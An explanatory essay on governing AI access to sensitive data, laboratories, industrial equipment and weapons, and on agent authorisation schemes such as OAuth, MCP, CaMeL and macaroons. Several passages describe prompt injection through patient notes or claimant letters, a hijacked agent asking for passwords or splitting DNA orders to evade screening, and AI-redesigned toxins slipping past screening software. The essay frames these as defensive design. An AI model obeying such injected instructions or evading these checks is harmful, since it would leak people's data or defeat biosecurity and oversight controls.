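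NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) changed the terms in April for developers, meaning people who build or maintain tools and repositories for the data. A separate committee approves developers for two years at a time. NIH can revoke their access without giving a reason and can ask a court for an injunction if they break the terms. They too must destroy all derivatives when they finish. A developer who wants to do research, even on methods, must also apply to an ordinary data access committee.

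A researcher who uses a coding agent can easily break the ban on public tools by accident. Suppose the cardiologist's analysis program crashes and prints the first five patient records in its error message. If the agent runs on a public AI service, it sends the message, including the records, to that service to work out what went wrong, even though nobody pasted anything into a chatbot. She could avoid this by running the model on the university's own approved computers, or by letting the agent work only with invented records.

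### What a trained model can reveal

If the cardiologist makes an unauthorised copy of a data file, an investigator can open it and see whose records it contains. An investigator can't open a trained model and read a list of the people whose records it was trained on, and the same problem arises with models trained on state secrets. The model can still leak information about patients. It may reproduce all or part of a record, or it may behave differently enough on records it was trained on to reveal whose were included. The second kind of leak can be serious even if the record's contents stay hidden. If a model's training data came only from patients at an HIV clinic, knowing that a man's record was included reveals that he attended the clinic.

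In a 2025 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Salman Dar and colleagues measured the first kind of leak. They trained image-generating models on CT, MRI and X-ray images, used them to produce synthetic scans, and searched those scans for copies of the training images with a separate program. The program classed about 37% of the patient data as memorised and about 69% of the synthetic scans as copies. Larger training sets reduced memorisation, while training a model for too long increased it.

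Hospitals hope to share synthetic scans instead of real ones, and a model that mostly produces copies defeats that purpose. But the study doesn't show that a stranger could identify the patients, since scans usually don't include names. Its percentages also don't apply to genomes or language models.

The harm from the second kind of leak depends on what an attacker already knows. Suppose a test flags a share a of the people who were in the training data and a share b of those who weren't. If the attacker starts with a probability π that a certain person was included, the probability after the test flags her is

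πa / (πa + (1 − π)b).

Suppose a hypothetical test flags 60% of the people who were in the data (a = 0.6) and 5% of those who were not (b = 0.05). If the attacker picks someone from a population in which 1% were in the data, a positive result raises the probability that the person was included from 1% to about 11%. If he already puts that probability at 50%, perhaps because he knows which hospital the person used, a positive result raises it to 92%. A model might therefore be fairly safe against a stranger but unsafe against an employer or a former spouse.

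Geneticists faced this problem before generative AI. In 2008, Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone with a person's DNA profile could sometimes tell from a study's summary statistics whether that person had taken part. NIH put such statistics behind access controls, then made most of them public again ten years later after reconsidering the risks and benefits. In its December draft, NIH suggests that these statistics typically shouldn't need controls.

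NIH could eventually treat trained models the same way, with looser rules for those that leak little. The scan study supports caution for now, but it also suggests that one rule for all generative models is crude, because memorisation varied with the size of the training set and how the researchers trained the model. The present rule also makes results harder to check. Once the cardiologist deletes her model, other scientists can't examine it, and have to get access to the data and train a new one. A rule based on testing would partly avoid this problem, though such tests can miss leaks.

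Another option is to let people use a model without giving them a copy. NIH already allows this in limited cases for imputation, which fills in missing parts of a person's genetic data by comparing it with a reference panel of other people's genomes. On one NIH-supported server, users upload their data and receive encrypted results but never get the panel, and the server deletes the data after seven days. The December draft asks whether approved users should be able to run such servers if they protect them against attacks and a federal agency funds or operates them. A hosted heart-failure model could work similarly, with limits on how often each user may query it, because an attacker can use queries alone to test whether a person's data was in the training set.

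### Bringing the analysis to the data

A secure research environment keeps data on computers that the data holder controls. Researchers log in to run their analysis there and can take away only results that meet the holder's rules. In many of these environments, staff check each result before releasing it.

NIH's All of Us programme aims to collect health and genetic data from at least a million people. Researchers must analyse the data on its cloud platform, while most other NIH repositories let them download data. The platform automatically alerts staff if someone moves a large amount of data, and the programme carries out random audits. Researchers may not publish results that correspond to fewer than 20 participants.

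Even so, Digital Health Insights reports that an inspector general recommended that the programme add a technical or equivalent control to prevent downloads of restricted data. This suggests that the platform relied partly on researchers obeying the rules. An agent might break such a rule without bad intent, for example by saving a table to another computer because its analysis runs faster there.

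OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on English patients' records, has a stricter design. Researchers write their programs using dummy data, and the platform then runs the programs on the real records. A coding agent could write and debug the whole analysis without seeing a patient's record, although staff would still have to check what the program produced.

### The Five Safes and AI agents

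Many secure environments decide on access using the "Five Safes", a framework developed at Britain's Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s. Reviewers assess the project, people, setting, data and outputs together, so stricter controls on one can make up for weaker controls on another.

| Part | Usual test | Difficulty with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | The purpose is lawful and worthwhile | The agent may choose steps that the approved purpose doesn't cover |
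| People | Users have the training and motivation to follow the rules | The agent can't sign an agreement or face a penalty |
| Settings | The environment prevents unauthorised use | A hosted model would send data outside it |
| Data | The data reveals as little about individuals as the project allows | The agent can quickly link details that together identify someone |
| Outputs | Released results don't reveal individuals | The agent can produce more results than staff can check |

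The setting is the easiest part to adapt. The data holder can install the model inside the environment and block outside connections. Even if text in a patient's notes hijacked the agent, the agent would have no direct way to send records outside the environment.

A committee can judge an agent's project as it would a person's, but a two-paragraph description leaves many choices to the agent. An agent asked to find whatever predicts heart failure might examine psychiatric diagnoses that the committee never considered. The data holder could reduce this risk by loading only the variables that the approved project needs.

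Removing names makes data safer, but the remaining details can still identify someone. Human researchers promise not to try to identify people, but an agent asked to remove duplicate records might compare birth years, postcodes and rare diagnoses across files and identify someone in the process. A rule against attempts to identify people doesn't clearly cover this, so the computing environment would have to limit which files an agent can combine.

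The "people" part of the test most clearly fails when applied to an AI agent. An agent may follow instructions well, but it has no job or reputation to lose, and retraining it after a violation repairs it rather than penalizing it. It makes more sense to treat the agent as software within the setting and apply the "people" test to the researcher who directs it. She can formally accept responsibility, but it is much less certain that she can supervise an agent that runs 500 analyses overnight.

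Output checks also depend on human speed. If a checker needs 15 minutes for each table, 500 tables would take 125 hours. Checking tables one at a time could also miss private information that can be worked out only by comparing them. Suppose one table gives the number of people with depression among 25 participants, and another gives the number among 24 of the same people. Both groups meet the minimum of 20, but subtracting one count from the other reveals whether the missing person has depression. A human researcher could produce such a pair, but an agent that tries hundreds of slightly different groups is far more likely to do so by accident. The data holder should therefore cap the number of results each project may export and compare new results with earlier ones.

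A trained model is an even harder output to check, because its weights don't show which patients' data it memorised. Until there is an accepted test for this, a secure environment can reasonably keep the model inside and release only its checked results.

### Grading biological data by its potential for misuse

Privacy controls protect the people described in a dataset, so they don't address the risk of misuse of data about dangerous viruses. Such data may not describe any patients, but it could help someone build an AI model that can design a worse pathogen.

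A 2026 proposal would control some of this data according to what a model could learn from it. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses the version published in *Science* as "Biological data governance in an age of AI". Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the approach, which would protect certain biological data the way institutions protect sensitive health records.

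The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels. A dataset's level depends on how much it is likely to add to "capabilities of concern" in a model trained on it, such as predicting which variants of a pandemic pathogen would spread more easily. Most biological data would stay open. Restrictions would begin with the kinds of pathogen data that add to these capabilities and tighten at each level.

The most important decision is which kinds of data belong at each level, since it determines what every scientist can download. Virologists know best what a model could learn from a dataset, but they have an interest in keeping their field open. Security officials have the opposite bias, and the history of over-classification suggests they would restrict too much if they decided alone. It would be sensible for a public body to set the levels with advice from both groups and publish its reasons where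 that is safe. Committees like NIH's could then judge individual applications, but they would need different expertise, because a consent form doesn't show whether a virologist's project is dangerous.

Jaime Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, writes that nobody has yet settled whether the controls can cover only data linked to human pathogens or must extend much further. She favours levels of control matched to risk over an all-or-nothing approach.

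Some evidence suggests that withholding data limits what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The model performed poorly on those viruses, but other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training it further on viral data. Leaving data out of one model therefore works much better if the data is also hard to get, which supports controlling access to the data itself.

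New controls can't recall data that is already public, as Axios points out, so they would mainly cover data from future experiments. Their value depends on how much more dangerous that data will be than what is already available, which nobody knows.

Supporters of open science have good objections to data controls. The same data can be useful for defence, because a model that predicts how a virus causes disease could also help scientists design safer vaccines. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that excluding data from training may mean excluding large amounts of it, and that the most competitive AI systems build on enormous general datasets. Controls would also make it harder for other scientists to check published results. They could disadvantage countries that need to respond quickly to an outbreak but have few institutions able to meet strict security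 rules.

NIH's experience gives these objections some support. In April 2024 it told its data access committees to reject all new requests from China, Russia and four other countries, partly because reviewing each one took too much work. A similar rule for virus data could exclude the scientists closest to a new outbreak. But NIH's committees approve most requests, so data can be controlled and still be available to researchers. The proposal is easier to defend if the restricted levels cover little data and scientists can get emergency access within hours.

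Governments could also restrict the finished tools. A January 2026 report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes basing access to each biological AI tool on the risk it poses. A vaccine laboratory could then use a powerful model without getting its training data, but this would not restrict a model that someone else had trained on the same data and released for anyone to download.

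## Access to industrial equipment, laboratories and weapons

A model that can design a dangerous virus does no harm until somebody makes the virus. Restricting access to equipment is therefore another safeguard, and software already operates a lot of equipment, including water pumps, laboratory robots and missile batteries.

Permission to operate equipment differs from permission to read a file. Opening a valve may have effects that nobody can undo. Commands often have to be given within a fixed time, because a tank can overflow while a command to close its inlet awaits approval. Safety law also applies, so a plant's owner has to protect people from the machinery as well as the computers from intruders.

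Engineers call the computers that run plants and power grids operational technology (OT). The US definition covers any programmable system that interacts with the physical environment, including fire controls and electronic door locks. The main official advice on connecting AI to OT is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025.

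### Four grades of access

A waterworks could give an AI system any of four grades of access.

| Grade | What the AI system may do | What stops it going further |
|---|---|---|
| Read | See flow, pressure and chlorine readings | A link that carries data only out of the plant |
| Advise | Recommend a new chlorine dose | Only the operator's console can change the dose |
| Adjust within limits | Change the dose inside a fixed range | A separate controller enforces the range |
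| Direct control | Start pumps and open valves | An independent safety shutdown |

Even read-only access to industrial equipment carries some risk. A pressure reading normally loses its value to a spy quickly, but CISA and its partners warn that a model trained on such readings may retain the information much longer.

Advice can also cause harm if operators trust it too much or receive too many false alarms. Suppose a waterworks has 200 pumps, and two will fail in the next month. An AI system flags both, but also flags 5% of the other 198, which is about ten pumps, so about five of every six warnings are wrong. The maintenance team may start ignoring the warnings, or waste money replacing good pumps. The agencies therefore want operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

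At the third grade, a controller outside the AI system corrects each proposed setting. Let u<sub>t</sub> be the chlorine dose the AI proposes at step t, x<sub>t</sub> the dose the plant uses, a and b the lowest and highest permitted doses, and r the largest permitted change in one step. The controller sets

x<sub>t</sub> = min(max(u<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t−1</sub> − r, a), x<sub>t−1</sub> + r, b).

For example, a system might keep a dose between 0.8 and 1.5 milligrams per litre and let it change by at most 0.1 every ten minutes. If the AI proposed raising the dose from 1.0 to 9, it would rise only to 1.1. The AI would need five steps to reach the upper limit, which would give staff most of an hour to notice.

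Limits on individual controls can still allow a dangerous combination of settings. For example, an AI might be allowed to set the flow into a tank as high as 100 cubic metres an hour and the flow out as low as 20. If it chose both extremes, 400 cubic metres of spare capacity would fill in five hours. The engineers would have to limit the tank's level as well as each valve.

### One-way links and safety shutdowns

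A one-way data link, or data diode, physically enforces read-only access. The plant's side has a transmitter and the other side has only a receiver, so no signal can travel back. Even an attacker who completely controls the AI system on the receiving side can't send a command to a pump through the link. Secret networks often use the same device in the opposite direction, letting data in but not out, because they need to prevent disclosure, whereas a plant mainly needs to protect its equipment from commands.

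CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the plant for AI to analyse, without giving the AI a lasting connection back in. The US nuclear regulator's cyber security guidance, first issued in 2010, already described networks in which data could only flow outwards from the computers most important to safety.

The diode no longer protects the plant once someone carries the AI's output back inside, as when an operator types in a bad recommendation or an engineer installs a faulty model. The one-way link also rules out the two highest grades of access, since an AI system outside the plant can't adjust anything through it.

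A safety shutdown works at every grade. In the overfilling tank, a float switch could cut the pump's power when the water reaches a certain height. The switch has its own sensor and wiring, and it works the same way whether a person, an AI system or an attacker turned the pump on.

Safety controllers can easily lose their independence. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to reach the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. Staff had reportedly left a physical key on the controllers in the position that allowed reprogramming. A fault in the attack shut down the plant, which exposed the intrusion. An AI system that could rewrite its own shutdown rules would have the same power as those attackers, so its permissions should never include access to the safety controllers.

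A shutdown also needs a safe state to move to. Stopping a pump usually prevents a flood, but stopping an aircraft's engines or a patient's ventilator could kill people. In those cases the backup has to be a simpler controller or a person who can take over.

### The December 2025 guidance

The guidance has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including how it fails and how staff may lose the skill to work without it.
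2. Decide whether AI suits the task at all, and examine the data, supplier and connections it would need.
3. Set up governance and testing, starting on equipment that isn't in service.
4. Build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

The agencies say conventional machine-learning models that predict faults or spot unusual readings already run close to the machinery, sometimes on the controllers. The agencies expect large language models to run mostly on business networks, using exported data, and write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant. They want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a fault can spread before operators notice it.

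They also apply some familiar access rules. Each AI system should appear in the logs under its own identity, separate from those of users and ordinary machines. Operators should be able to turn off AI features that suppliers build into devices. The plant should return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI's performance drops below a set threshold.

The agencies write that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." This rules out blaming the AI, without specifying which humans are responsible. Owners, equipment makers and AI suppliers are supposed to divide the duties in advance. If they don't, an operator could be blamed for a model she didn't choose and couldn't inspect.

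The guidance is voluntary and acknowledges that current AI standards mostly suit office computing. Some older rules are binding, such as North America's grid standards, which require utilities to record a reason for each connection they permit across the boundary of a protected control network and to refuse all others by default. These requirements also apply to an AI system's connection, but they don't cover the quality of the AI's advice.

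### Who may order an experiment

In an automated laboratory, robots measure, mix and heat samples according to a program. Some companies run these as "cloud labs", where customers submit experiments over the internet. In 2023, Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4 that planned chemical reactions and wrote the code for laboratory robots to carry them out.

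A laboratory can limit an agent to reading results, proposing experiments, or choosing from a menu of approved reactions, or it can let the agent write any program the robots can run. A menu is much easier to check than free programming because a chemist can review each reaction and its permitted quantities beforehand. With free programming, the laboratory needs software that examines every step for dangerous mixtures, and the software's database may not include a new reaction.

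The authority to handle dangerous material belongs to people and institutions. For example, a US laboratory must register with the government before it holds certain pathogens and toxins, and staff with access to them need an FBI security risk assessment. An AI agent can't obtain either approval for itself, but it may work through an approved scientist's account. A cloud lab should therefore check that the scientist's project allows each experiment instead of relying on her general approval.

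Buying material requires a separate permission. Companies that make synthetic DNA commonly screen orders by checking who the customer is and comparing the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. In 2024 the White House published a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

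Sequence screening works equally well whether a person or an agent places the order. Customer screening is weaker against an agent, because a hijacked agent would order in the name of a real scientist with a good record. A supplier could reduce this risk by asking the scientist to confirm unusual orders through a channel the agent can't use. Comparing orders between suppliers would also help, since an agent could easily split a suspicious sequence into pieces and buy them from different companies.

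AI can also make the sequence check harder. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI tools to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins, and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers didn't make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

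### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's rules on weapons that choose their own targets are in Directive 3000.09, which it last updated in January 2023. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains its three categories:

- An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.
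- An operator-supervised weapon can do the same, but a person watches and can stop it.
- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected.

The directive doesn't ban any of these, but it requires that weapons let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government said in 2016 that it left this phrase flexible on purpose, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive doesn't require a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

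Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The Department of War says that a weapon must have proved reliable and effective under realistic conditions, and that its users must follow the laws of war.

Many weapons don't need this review. Semi-autonomous weapons are generally exempt, and DefenseScoop (2023) lists several other exemptions. One covers supervised weapons that defend bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the weapons target objects such as missiles. Senior officials can also waive the review for "urgent military need" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Developers may have avoided building weapons that would need it, or the exemptions may have covered everything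 they wanted to build.

Breaking Defense found that the 2023 update added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. Experts told the publication that these additions made it feasible for a weapons developer to complete the review. That seems an improvement, because officials are more likely to follow a procedure, and less likely to look for ways around it, when it is clear.

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on what it is permitted to do as well as what it can do. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each strike. A drone with that restriction is semi-autonomous. If a commander could remove the restriction by changing a setting, the drone would move to another category with no change in hardware. The review is therefore useful only if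 such a change also needs approval.

Even a person's choice of target can become outdated. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, it isn't clear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected.

The GAO's survey of ten Pentagon AI projects suggests that official principles don't always reach the people building the systems. KJZZ reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible AI principles. The auditor who led the work noted that these principles are in a memo, which has less force than a departmental instruction.

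### Attempts to change the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, but by mid-November the department did not appear to have published a new version. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how a rushed update would protect troops if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgment. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the 2023 version, was less worried and told Breaking Defense that Trump's order contained more continuity than change.

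The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the review into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee's draft defence bill would require a way to stop each weapon, records of how it selected targets, and a register of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would check that weapons work in realistic conditions, although the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, published by War on the Rocks, explains that the House passed a different version in July, but Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version over the war with Iran. Congress had not agreed on a final bill by mid-November.

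Hegseth has shortened the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. In a memo of 28 September, he told lawyers to review each one within 10 days of getting the information they need, and told commanders to weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon (summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo doesn't change the rules on when troops may fire. Faster approval makes sense when the threat is already overhead, and one service can reasonably reuse another's safety tests. But a test at a desert base may reveal little about how a weapon behaves near a civilian airport, so reviewers would need to check that the conditions match.

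### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have made stronger promises about nuclear weapons, but most concern only the final decision.

| Commitment | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French statement, 2022 | Removing people from actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | AI that assists those people |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Giving AI the decision to use nuclear weapons | AI in warning, planning, targeting and communications |
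| US law, section 1638, December 2024 | As policy, AI that weakens nuclear safeguards or replaces the human actions needed to carry out a president's decision | AI in early warning and communications |
| Senate committee draft, June 2026 (not law) | AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | AI in choosing nuclear targets |

Presidents Biden and Xi made the 2024 statement when they met in Peru. It affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it isn't a treaty and gives neither side a way to check the other's systems. Russia didn't join this statement or the 2022 one.

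Section 1638 says that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", as quoted in Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The safeguards it names include checking that orders come from the command authorities. The section sets a policy but doesn't create a criminal offence. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* confirms that the policy allows AI in early warning systems. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, has a reason to praise it but openly describes this limit.

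The three-country statement is broader than the others because it also covers actions that inform a decision. A president with a few minutes to respond will depend heavily on the warning system. If an AI system wrongly reported an attack, she could make the final choice herself, as all four texts require, and still start a war by mistake.

In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. An AI system that merged all the evidence into a single confident warning might have hidden the number of missiles from him. Human control of a launch decision therefore requires people who can see the original evidence and have time to question it.

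### Whether irreversible operations should ever be automatic

Many people would go further and say that no machine should carry out an irreversible operation without a person's approval:

1. Nobody can undo some operations, such as firing a missile.
2. An automatic system will sometimes order one by mistake.
3. A person who has to approve each operation can catch the mistake.
4. So a person should approve every irreversible operation.

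Requiring human approval before an AI system acts can be unsafe when equipment must respond faster than a person can. Protective relays on a power grid can disconnect a damaged line in under a tenth of a second, before anyone could read a warning. Waiting for approval could destroy equipment or cause a wider blackout, and that damage may be as irreversible as the effects of acting.

Human approval also may not help much when there is little time to decide. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew, after the system classified the jet as an incoming missile. People decided to fire, but the British inquiry found that they had only about a minute to make the decision.

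A better test compares the two mistakes. Let q be the probability that an alarm is real, M the extra harm from waiting for a person when it is real, and F the harm from acting when it is false. Automatic action does less expected harm when qM > (1 − q)F, which means

q > F / (F + M).

Suppose shutting down a nuclear reactor for a false alarm costs £1 million in lost electricity, while waiting during a real emergency would cost £10 billion. Automatic shutdown is then worthwhile even if only one alarm in 10,000 is real. It also prevents irreversible damage, and engineers can restart the reactor after a false alarm.

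This does little to justify putting a language model in charge of a plant's emergency systems. The relay and the reactor shutdown respond to a few measurements according to fixed rules, and engineers can test them thoroughly. A language model is harder to test, and it is far slower than the relay if it takes several seconds to answer.

The comparison is harder for defensive weapons. If a false alarm would kill two pilots and a missed missile would kill 200 sailors, automatic fire is justified under the formula whenever the chance of a real attack exceeds about 1%. But in peacetime almost every aircraft near a ship is harmless, so the chance will usually be much lower. It is reasonable to limit automatic fire to expected attacks and a narrow class of targets, with a person able to switch it off. The directive's exemption for base defence covers roughly this kind of weapon, but other rules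 determine when commanders may use it.

For nuclear retaliation, F is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. M is much smaller for a country with missile submarines at sea, because the submarines would probably survive a first strike and could respond hours later. The required probability is then close to 1, and no warning system can be that reliable against a kind of attack it has never had to detect. A country that feared losing all its weapons, or all its leaders, in the first strike would have a larger M. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to make retaliation possible after its leaders were dead, but by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to send the launch order.

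## How an agent's permissions are issued, limited and withdrawn

A float switch can stop a pump regardless of an AI system's commands. The benefits office's assistant works only through software accounts, so the office has no comparable physical safeguard and has to rely on credentials, checks on the assistant's requests, and rules about where data may go.

Suppose the clerk asks the assistant at 10 a.m. to write the auditor a report on cases closed since July. The office has to give the assistant enough access to produce the report, stop it from doing much else, and take the access away afterwards.

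### Giving the agent its own identity

The clerk could give the assistant her password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, reports that people now commonly share work and personal credentials with agents, though it gives no figures. The records server then can't distinguish the assistant from the clerk, so if the assistant changes a claimant's file at 3 a.m., the log shows her name. The assistant also gets every permission she has. Running it under her account on her laptop has much the same effect.

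The office should instead register the assistant as a separate account. Microsoft, which sells identity software, recommends a dedicated identity for each agent, with a stated purpose and a named person who is responsible for it. The account can stay the same for years, while its extra permissions expire when a task ends. Log entries should show the agent, the user it was acting for, the permission it used and what it did.

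The assistant's software can prove its identity with a cryptographic key instead of a password. SPIFFE, an open standard, provides a way to issue such identities to running programs. This works only if the key stays secret, and it doesn't show whose instructions the program is following. An assistant that follows a hidden instruction in a claimant's letter still identifies itself correctly.

Online shops have more trouble, because customers choose their own agents and can share their passwords with them. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user, but NIST describes this as early work.

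### Tokens and scopes

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for letting one program use another service on a person's behalf without her password. In the benefits office it could work like this:

1. The assistant's software sends the clerk to the office's login server with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes.
2. She logs in there and agrees to the list.
3. The login server gives the software a one-time code, which the software exchanges for an access token.
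4. The software attaches the token to each request, and the records server checks it before answering.

The token is a short digital record that the login server signs, so changing "read" to "write" would invalidate the signature. It might contain the following:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | the clerk | Records whose authority the assistant is using |
| Actor | the report assistant | Identifies the program that is calling |
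| Audience | the records server | Tells other servers to reject the token |
| Scope | read closed cases | Limits the operations |
| Expiry | 10:10 a.m. | Ends the access after ten minutes |

OAuth calls the user who approves the request the "resource owner". The term fits someone sharing her own photographs, but the clerk doesn't own the case records. Her approval covers only her part of the intersection rule, so the login server must also apply the office's and the ministry's limits.

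An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it. Making it expire after ten minutes limits what a thief can do with it. Many agents instead use API keys, which may last for years, often give access to a whole service, and tend to end up in configuration files and logs. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties each token to a private key. The assistant signs every request with the key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. This doesn't stop an attacker who hijacks the assistant, because the assistant will sign the attacker's requests.

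Ibrahim and Li raise a different problem. A token's contents stay fixed after the login server issues it. If the ministry makes a case confidential at 10:04, the clerk's token still lists the same scope until 10:10. So the records server has to check the current rules as well as the token's signature.

### The Model Context Protocol

The assistant needs a records search, an email tool and perhaps a statistics service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives such tools a common format, so an agent can find and call the tools on a server without custom code. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

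For authorisation, MCP follows the draft OAuth 2.1 standard, which improves the security of token exchange but delegates access in the same way as OAuth 2.0. The assistant gets a token for the records tool's server and a separate one for the email tool's server. Each server should reject tokens meant for the other. Otherwise, a malicious tool could use the token it received to read the clerk's cases on another server.

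MCP's authorisation controls who may call a tool server but doesn't limit what the server can do with its own credentials. If the records tool logs in to the database with an administrator's password, it can open any case, however narrow the clerk's token is. The tool becomes a confused deputy unless it checks the clerk's permissions itself. MCP also has a feature for requesting more information from the user during a task. A hijacked agent could use this feature to ask for the clerk's password, and the protocol warns against using it for sensitive information.

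### Checking each call

The clerk approved sending one report to one auditor. A typical mail scope only gives permission to "send mail", so the office can lose her limits on recipient and content when it turns her approval into a token. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a condition. Let ⟦P⟧ be the effects that the approved policy P allows, and F the effects that the office's credentials and checks would let through, described in the same terms. The office needs

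F ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

If F includes mailing the report to a journalist, the condition fails even though the token is genuine and the mail server checks it correctly.

The office could put the missing limits in the token by using an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets tokens carry more detail than a simple scope. The office could also install a checker between the assistant's runtime and the mail server. When the assistant proposes an email, the checker compares the recipient with the auditor's address in the staff directory, the attachment with the version the clerk approved, and the number of messages with the limit of one. If an injected instruction made the assistant copy in a stranger, the email would fail the recipient check.

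Progent, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, checks conditions on each tool call. ToolFence also checks where a sensitive value came from, so it could reject an address that the assistant found in a claimant's letter. Other systems keep a history of the assistant's actions, because reading medical notes and then connecting to an outside service may be dangerous even if either action would be fine alone.

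These checks work only if every route to the resource passes through the checker. If the office lets the assistant run scripts, the checker may receive only a harmless-looking call to "run analysis" while the script opens its own internet connection. Some systems therefore confine the whole process or intercept its web requests. The checker also needs an accurate and current description of what each tool does. Even a perfect checker would pass a report with false totals if the report went to the right person in the approved form.

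### Limiting where data may flow

Bell–LaPadula gives a whole session one label, but newer systems label each piece of data separately. Let R(x) be the people who may receive item x. If the assistant makes an item z from x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>, then

R(z) = R(x<sub>1</sub>) ∩ R(x<sub>2</sub>) ∩ … ∩ R(x<sub>n</sub>),

and the system lets the assistant send z to a person r only if r ∈ R(z).

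Suppose the clerk and the auditor may both see the closed-case data, but only the clerk may see medical notes. A table of regional totals from the closed cases can go to the auditor. If the assistant adds a paragraph based on a medical note, that paragraph can go only to the clerk, but the table can still go to the auditor. Someone with the right authority can still release the paragraph, which engineers call declassification.

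This tracking needs a program that records which inputs produced each output, and a language model that reads everything at once doesn't do that. CaMeL avoids this problem by using two models. The first receives the clerk's request and writes a short plan in code to find the cases, summarise them, and send the summary to the auditor. The second, which has no tools, reads the records and letters. An ordinary program runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks the policy before each tool call. A hidden instruction in a letter reaches only the second model, which can't send anything.

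The second model can still return a wrong total. Zhou and Zhang also point out that a very short answer may carry a lot of authority. Suppose the second model has to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the draft has approval for release. A letter containing the words "approved for release" might cause the model to answer "yes" and confidential data to be sent outside the office. The plan should take that answer from the approval record instead of the letter.

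Information-flow control also depends on correct labels, and it can interfere with the assistant's work. An assistant's next step often depends on the contents of a document it has yet to read, which a plan fixed in advance may not allow for. This hardly matters for a routine report, but it would be a serious drawback for an investigator who chooses each step based on the last file she opened.

### Passing a smaller grant to a sub-agent

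If the assistant hands the northern region's cases to a sub-agent, it should pass on permission for those cases only. Macaroons, a kind of token that Arnar Birgisson and colleagues described in 2014, let it do this without contacting the login server again. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions to it but can't remove them.

Let k be a secret key that the records server holds, and H a keyed checksum that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The token starts with

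s<sub>0</sub> = H(k, identifier).

Each added condition c<sub>i</sub> replaces the checksum with

s<sub>i</sub> = H(s<sub>i−1</sub>, c<sub>i</sub>).

The login server adds "read closed cases only" and gives the assistant s<sub>1</sub>. The assistant adds "northern region only" and gives the sub-agent s<sub>2</sub> with the list of conditions. The sub-agent can add a third condition, such as an earlier expiry. To remove the second condition, it would need s<sub>1</sub>, which it can't compute from s<sub>2</sub>. The records server has k, so it can recompute the chain and check that every condition holds.

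The arithmetic can't prevent a poor choice of conditions. Some systems use a language model to match a sub-agent's task with suitable scopes, and if the model chooses too broadly, the sub-agent gets a secure token that permits more than its task needs. A hijacked assistant could also hand over its own token, which is wider than the sub-agent's.

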